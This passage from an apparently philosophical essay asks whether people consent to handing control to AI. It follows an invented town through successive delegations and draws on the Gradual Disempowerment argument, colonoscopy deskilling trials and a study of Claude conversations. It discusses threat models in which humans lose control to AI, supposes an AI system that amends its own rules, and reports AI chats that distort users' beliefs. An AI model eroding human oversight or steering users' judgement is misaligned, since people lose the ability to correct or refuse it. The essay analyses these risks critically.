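Competition also pushes people to delegate when they would prefer not to. Suppose the towns around the invented town let AI systems decide building permits within an hour, and builders start to go there. The town's council then votes for its third step, though most members would rather all the towns had kept their clerks. The vote is express consent to the third step, but the members cast it because of what the other towns have done.

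Nozick held that a choice is still voluntary when the person's alternatives are limited by nature, or by other people who had a right to act as they did. He imagined 26 women and 26 men who all rank the members of the other sex in the same order. The top two marry, then the next two, until only the last woman and the last man remain, each of whom would have preferred any of the 25 already married. Nozick thought that they still marry voluntarily. He said the same of a worker who must take a job or starve, provided that everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights.

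By this test, the town's third step is voluntary, because the neighbouring towns had a right to buy the software. A firm that adopts AI because its competitors have lower costs is also choosing voluntarily. But a country that lets AI control its missiles because a hostile neighbour threatens to invade is not choosing voluntarily, since the neighbour has no right to invade.

Cohen objected to defining freedom by rights in this way. If only wrongful interference takes away freedom, a rightly imprisoned murderer is not unfree, though he cannot leave his cell. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti proposed instead that a choice is not voluntary when a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. On her view, the starving worker does not choose voluntarily, even if nobody has wronged him. The town's council probably does, because losing a few builders is tolerable, but a small firm that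 would go bankrupt without AI probably doesn't.

Olsaretti's test is the better one for judging consent, because a person with no acceptable alternative will go along with almost anything, whoever is to blame for the lack of one. Under this test, competitive pressure does not always make a choice involuntary. A defender can reasonably say that many firms under pressure to use AI could refuse and survive.

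Even a firm that delegates voluntarily consents only to its own delegation. Its choice shows that it would rather delegate than hold back while others go ahead, but it may still wish that none of them had started.

### What an agreement to slow down would show

One way to find out what rivals want is to let them make a binding agreement. Suppose that each of two countries most wants to be the only one to delegate control to AI and least wants to be the only one to hold back, but would rather both held back than both delegated. With no agreement, both delegate. If they can make a treaty that each can check and enforce, they can choose between holding back together and delegating together. Signing it shows that they preferred holding back together all along, and that their earlier delegations were no sign that they wanted a world where everyone delegates.

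The economist Thomas Schelling discussed a similar case in 1973. Ice hockey players went without helmets, even when they thought this was foolish, because the other players didn't wear them. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979. Someone who had watched only games from the 1960s might have concluded that the players did not care about head injuries.

Nozick had no objection to such agreements if they were voluntary. He considered people who would give to the poor only if others did too, and answered that they could all sign a contract to give on condition that the others gave. He would not have let them compel the few who refused to sign, and suggested that they try to ignore them.

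Such an agreement can work for the 1,000 people. If 990 of them agree not to delegate and ten refuse, the ten each end up with 4.9, and those who signed lose only 0.1 each instead of the 5 that everyone loses without an agreement. Those who signed are better off than with no agreement as long as fewer than 500 people refuse. They may still resent the ten, and some may leave the agreement because of it.

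A refusal to sign is harder to interpret than a signature. A government may refuse because it prefers a world that delegates to AI, doubts that it could detect cheating, hopes to win the race, or wants a different agreement. Nozick noted that everyone might prefer some compulsory scheme to a voluntary one without all preferring the same one, since one person might want a proportional tax and another a progressive one. Countries could likewise all want to slow down but disagree about which systems to limit or who should inspect them.

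A signature can also mislead if companies have other reasons for signing. Leading firms might welcome a slowdown because it keeps newcomers out, just as manufacturers have often agreed to limit output so they could charge more. If outsiders can join an agreement between AI companies on equal terms, and the companies give up profits by signing, the agreement is better evidence that they want a slower race. It would still show only what the companies want, so their customers and people who have never used their products would need their own vote.

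## How growing dependence weakens the power to refuse

The power to take back a delegated task is only as useful as people's ability to exercise it, which can shrink without any change in the law. A council may keep its right to cancel an AI system for years after losing the staff who could do the work instead. It then becomes harder to refuse, and harder to tell from people's conduct whether they would like to.

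### What staying shows as leaving gets harder

The more someone would lose by refusing or giving up an AI system, the less an observer can learn from her continued use about how much she minds its control. Suppose her loss from leaving and her dislike of being under the system's control are measured on the same scale, and she leaves if her dislike is greater than the loss. If she would lose 2 by leaving, staying shows that her dislike is at most 2, so she hardly minds. If she would lose 150, she might stay with a dislike of 149.

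Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 residents do not mind its AI system at all, 300 dislike it by 40, and 100 dislike it by 120.

| Cost of leaving | Residents who leave | Residents who stay | Share of those staying who dislike the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 600 | none |
| 50 | 100 | 900 | one third |
| 150 | 0 | 1,000 | 40 percent |

Residents hold the same opinions in every row, but a council that only counted users would see its apparent support grow from 600 people to everybody. When leaving costs 150, the council learns nothing about a resident's opinion from seeing her stay, because she would stay whatever she thought. Hume's passenger on the ship is the extreme case of this.

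As a defender may point out, leaving often gets harder because the system gets better, which is a reason to welcome it. But leaving also gets harder when the alternatives disappear. Suppose the system is worth 30 more to a resident than the old permit office. While the office is open, she would lose 30 by giving up the system, and staying shows that she prefers it to the office even with the control it brings. If the council then closes the office, she can't build anything without the system, and she would lose 150 by leaving. Staying now shows only that she would rather have the system than no permit. She may still prefer it to the old office, but nobody can learn that from what she does.

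A high exit cost is not evidence against the system either, since all 1,000 residents might be happy with it. The council could ask them. A resident who cannot do without the system may still be able to criticise it safely, and she would risk nothing in a secret ballot. But a vote to switch the system off would impose the exit cost on everyone, so the town would vote to keep it even if every resident disliked it by 120.

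People may also stop wanting what they cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Some of the 400 might likewise stop minding the system once they could no longer leave it. On Stephen Puryear's view, they would be staying willingly unless someone had manipulated them. Their contentment would be real, but it would not show what they would have chosen when they could still leave.

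### Why institutions might stop needing people

A whole society could also find it harder to stop relying on AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the institutions cannot run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people. If AI systems took over that work, institutions could drift away from what people want even if every system did what its operator told it to.

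In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to labour. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because she earns money from her own work. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, strikes would lose their force, and firms would have less reason to make what people need. Kulveit and colleagues expected firms and students to stop investing in a skill as soon as they thought AI would take it over, so people who could do the work without AI would become scarce before AI could fully replace them.

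They distinguished two outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs. The milder outcome could be hard to notice, since the economy would be growing and most people would be better off.

For culture, the argument is that songs, customs and ideologies have always needed people to carry them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that wrote, spread and consumed culture among themselves would remove this limit. Opting out would also become harder. Once much of a society's conversation and entertainment passed through AI, a person who avoided it would lose touch with others, and she might need AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the courts.

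States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compared a state that lived on AI profits to "rentier" states that live on oil and can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order, and machines might not. Solving one problem could worsen another. If a government paid an income to everyone whose job had gone, people would come to depend on the state just as it was ceasing to depend on them.

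Besides the problem of evidence, growing dependence on AI weakens people's power to refuse. Withdrawing consent has usually meant withholding something that others need, such as labour, money or obedience. If nobody needs these things any more, people can object clearly and still change nothing.

### Whether people would lose their hold

The economist Tyler Cowen called this one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was far from convinced. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted and answered his objections. Cowen asked, much as Richard Sutton had, when humans had ever been in control. Mowshowitz replied that no single body had been in control, but that people's choices, though very unequally weighted, had shaped events, and that people could change institutions that failed them badly enough.

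Cowen also expected many people to own AI systems, which would check one another. He pointed out that an individual already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but that societies hardly ever unite to exploit one person. He also saw no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude against humans. Mowshowitz answered that the argument does not involve collusion. He thought owners who let their AI systems act freely would outcompete those who kept checking them, so ownership would soon mean little.

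Mowshowitz is right about collusion, but his reply on ownership rests on a prediction. Nobody knows how far a firm would fall behind its rivals if it let AI run its daily business and kept the power to overrule it. If the gap were small, many owners would keep that power. If it were large, a government could require every firm in its territory to oversee its AI, though foreign rivals would remain a problem.

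David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, defended the argument in an August 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. States in the West have treated their people well for two or three centuries, he said, "because they've needed us". Like Matthew Barnett, he compared humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, but drew a gloomier lesson. The aristocrats had land and connections and could see what was happening, yet they missed most of the new wealth and, as far as he understood, ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

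Duvenaud admitted that he had no decisive argument that people would fail to keep even a small share of the wealth forever, and called the future of their property rights one of the fuzzier parts of the story. Wiblin pointed out that people without jobs would have more time than ever to protest, and AI to help them do it. Duvenaud agreed, and thought that this was exactly why governments would restrict their freedom. He still put the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, a personal estimate rather than a result of the argument.

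The comparison with oil states is only limited grounds for pessimism. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, though it is only a partial test of the argument because its citizens still pay high taxes and do most of the country's work. Pensioners are a closer test, since most of them no longer work and rich democracies spend heavily on them. But they vote in large numbers, and younger voters expect to be old one day. People who had lost their economic value might keep their political rights in the same way for a long time. They would then depend on nobody in power wanting to take those rights away, which is a weaker position than being needed.

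### Doctors who worked with AI

The argument assumes that people will lose both the ability and the occasion to do without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The system ran only on some days, so the study could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

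Nineteen doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 before, carried out 1,443 such examinations. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

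The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often men, and other things may have changed at the centres over the winter. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified no other direct evidence of lost skill. Budzyń and his co-authors described their work as designed to generate hypotheses.

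In a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often a doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9 percent of examinations before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last figure was no different from the first. The six experienced doctors stayed at about 27 or 28 percent throughout.

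Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the two studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped, and any loss of skill might fade once doctors stop using the tool. The Norwegian trial was also less able to detect a small loss, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Trainees also improve with time, which could hide some decline. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no loss. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called that result "a reassuring signal".

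If skills do return when people stop using AI, dependence is less serious than it first appears, since leaving would mostly mean a few bad months. But everyone in both studies already knew how to do colonoscopies and kept doing them, and the AI only marked suspicious spots on a screen. Neither study can show how quickly a town would recover after ten years without training anyone to draw up a budget.

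van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that the journal printed under the Polish study's own title, preferred to speak of "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to something else, as people did when calculators arrived. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with it and without it.

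### What Claude's users thought at the time and afterwards

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a loss of judgement in ordinary conversations with Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, because someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still use GPS to go where she wants.

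Claude models rated how likely each of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 was to have such effects. On a test set, more than 95 percent of their ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Severe risk was rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those on software.

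Fewer conversations contained signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048 percent, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In 0.018 percent, they had taken actions that did not fit their values, typically sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written. Some of these users told Claude "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

To find out what people thought at the time, the study used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average where users had already acted against their values but above average where they had adopted false beliefs, and most users in the latter group showed no regret.

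A person's approval of an AI system while she is using it can be a poor guide to what she will think of it later, and in some cases she may never find out that she was wrong. This weakens the inference from use to approval, but only for the small share of conversations in question. The paper also acknowledges that its results might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, which a defender of the handover could fairly cite. But wanting somebody else to write a difficult message is very different from wanting somebody else to govern.

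The study could not follow users across conversations, so it did not measure whether they became less able to decide for themselves. It covered only Claude, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the study could not determine whether this was due to a change in Claude, in its users, or in which users left ratings. According to the study, its figures for actual harm are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message may never come back to say so.

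### Small first requests

The town's first five votes made its sixth proposal look more ordinary. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported a similar effect in two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In one, they telephoned housewives and asked a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours listing everything in the women's cupboards. Of the women who had first been asked the questions, 53 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent of those who heard only the large request.

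In the other experiment, a researcher asked people to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" on their front lawn. Only 17 percent of people who had received no earlier request agreed. Among those whom a different researcher had asked two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving, 76 percent agreed. Nearly half agreed even when the first request was to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful.

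Later research found that this effect, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect, was weaker. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the studies from the next fifteen years and found a small average increase in compliance, with nearly half the studies showing no effect or the opposite one. Jerry Burger's 1999 review explained some of the variation. A small first request worked better when people carried it out and when the second request continued it, but it could backfire when the same person made the second request immediately. The town's steps meet both conditions for a stronger effect, since the council carried out each change and the next one built on it.

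Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments also escalated in small steps. In the version he published in 1963, an experimenter told 40 men to give another man an electric shock whenever he answered wrongly, starting at 15 volts and rising by 15 volts each time. The shocks were fake, but 26 of the 40 men went up to 450 volts. One explanation is that each shock was barely worse than the last, so a man who stopped had to ask himself why he had not stopped sooner. Milgram never tested this by asking for a strong shock at the outset, and the experimenter was also telling the volunteers to go on. Many of them later said they had doubted the shocks were real.

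Dominic Packer (2008) reanalysed eight of Milgram's experiments and found that people who refused to continue were most likely to do so at 150 volts. At that step the man receiving the shocks first demanded to be let out, though the voltage rose by no more than at other steps. People can apparently stop partway through a gradual process when they see that its nature has changed. A councillor who opposed the sixth step would therefore do well to tell the others which of their powers the system could remove the next morning.

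### Whether the sixth vote is free

None of these findings makes the sixth vote invalid. About a quarter of the people who had first heard the small request still turned down the ugly sign. The council also debates its proposals in public, with time to think. The earlier votes make it less certain that members would have agreed if the sixth proposal had come first, but people can be influenced to some degree and still consent.

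The consequences of refusing matter more. A town that refuses the sixth step can stay at the fifth only as long as the supplier supports the current system. Suppose the supplier announces that its next version must be able to amend its own rules, and that it will stop supporting the old one in the spring. Refusing now means deciding permits and drawing up budgets without the system. Before the first vote, that would have changed nothing, since the town's clerks and officials were already doing this work. By the sixth vote, the clerks have left and no councillor has written a budget for years.

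A vote in favour would then show only that members prefer the sixth step to a town that cannot issue permits. If that alternative is unacceptable, the vote is not voluntary on Serena Olsaretti's test. It would also matter who had described the alternative to them, because members who had relied on the system for every report might have nobody else to ask whether the town could manage without it.

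Refusing became harder with nearly every step, but this was never on the council's agenda. Before each vote, the council could have asked what it would take to go back.

### Electricity, markets and medicine

People have long depended on things they could not give up, and have mostly kept the power to govern them. A city without electricity would soon run short of clean water, yet parliaments decide on what terms companies may sell power. Britain's Parliament nationalised the whole industry in the 1940s and sold it off around 1990. A diabetic who cannot live without insulin can still change her doctor, sue the hospital or vote for a party that promises to cap the price. Even the lawyers in Kulveit and colleagues' example work under rules that legislatures can change.

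Dependence can also be a reasonable choice. A farmer's daughter who moves to the city relies on strangers for every meal, but she may eat better and work less than her parents did. A patient who accepts a pacemaker has good reason to rely on a device that may be very dangerous to give up. Few people would say that either had been foolish or had lost their freedom.

Dependence gives power to the supplier. In the winter of 1973–74, British miners cut the supply of coal, and the government put much of industry on a three-day week to save electricity. The prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election on the question of who governed Britain and lost office. Voters made the final decision, and the miners were voters too, who needed wages and public sympathy. A supplier that needed neither could have held out much longer.

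Dependence on AI would differ from these cases if it also took away people's means of governing what they depend on. Unlike power stations, AI systems might write the reports, draft the rules and check compliance for the officials who regulate them, leaving those officials unable to judge the systems without their help. The difference would grow if the suppliers no longer needed people as customers or workers, and if no rival system or trained staff could take over. These conditions are all matters of degree. Today's AI companies need paying customers and compete with one another, and most organisations that use AI could still do without it, so most present dependence on AI is more like dependence on electricity than a handover of control.

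Bales notes that on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view, the ability to control people illegitimately is enough to dominate them, even if no one uses it. On that view, a population that could not do without its AI systems might be dominated while living very well. Someone who rejects Pettit's view may think that these people have lost nothing yet, but she should admit that they could do little if the systems began to treat them badly.

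Hospitals depend on the grid but keep diesel generators and test them regularly. The town could similarly decide permits by hand for one week each season and have officials draw up part of the budget themselves. It would have to pay people to practise work that the system does faster, while neighbouring towns that skipped the practice would save that money. But the council would learn four times a year what the town would lose by refusing the system.
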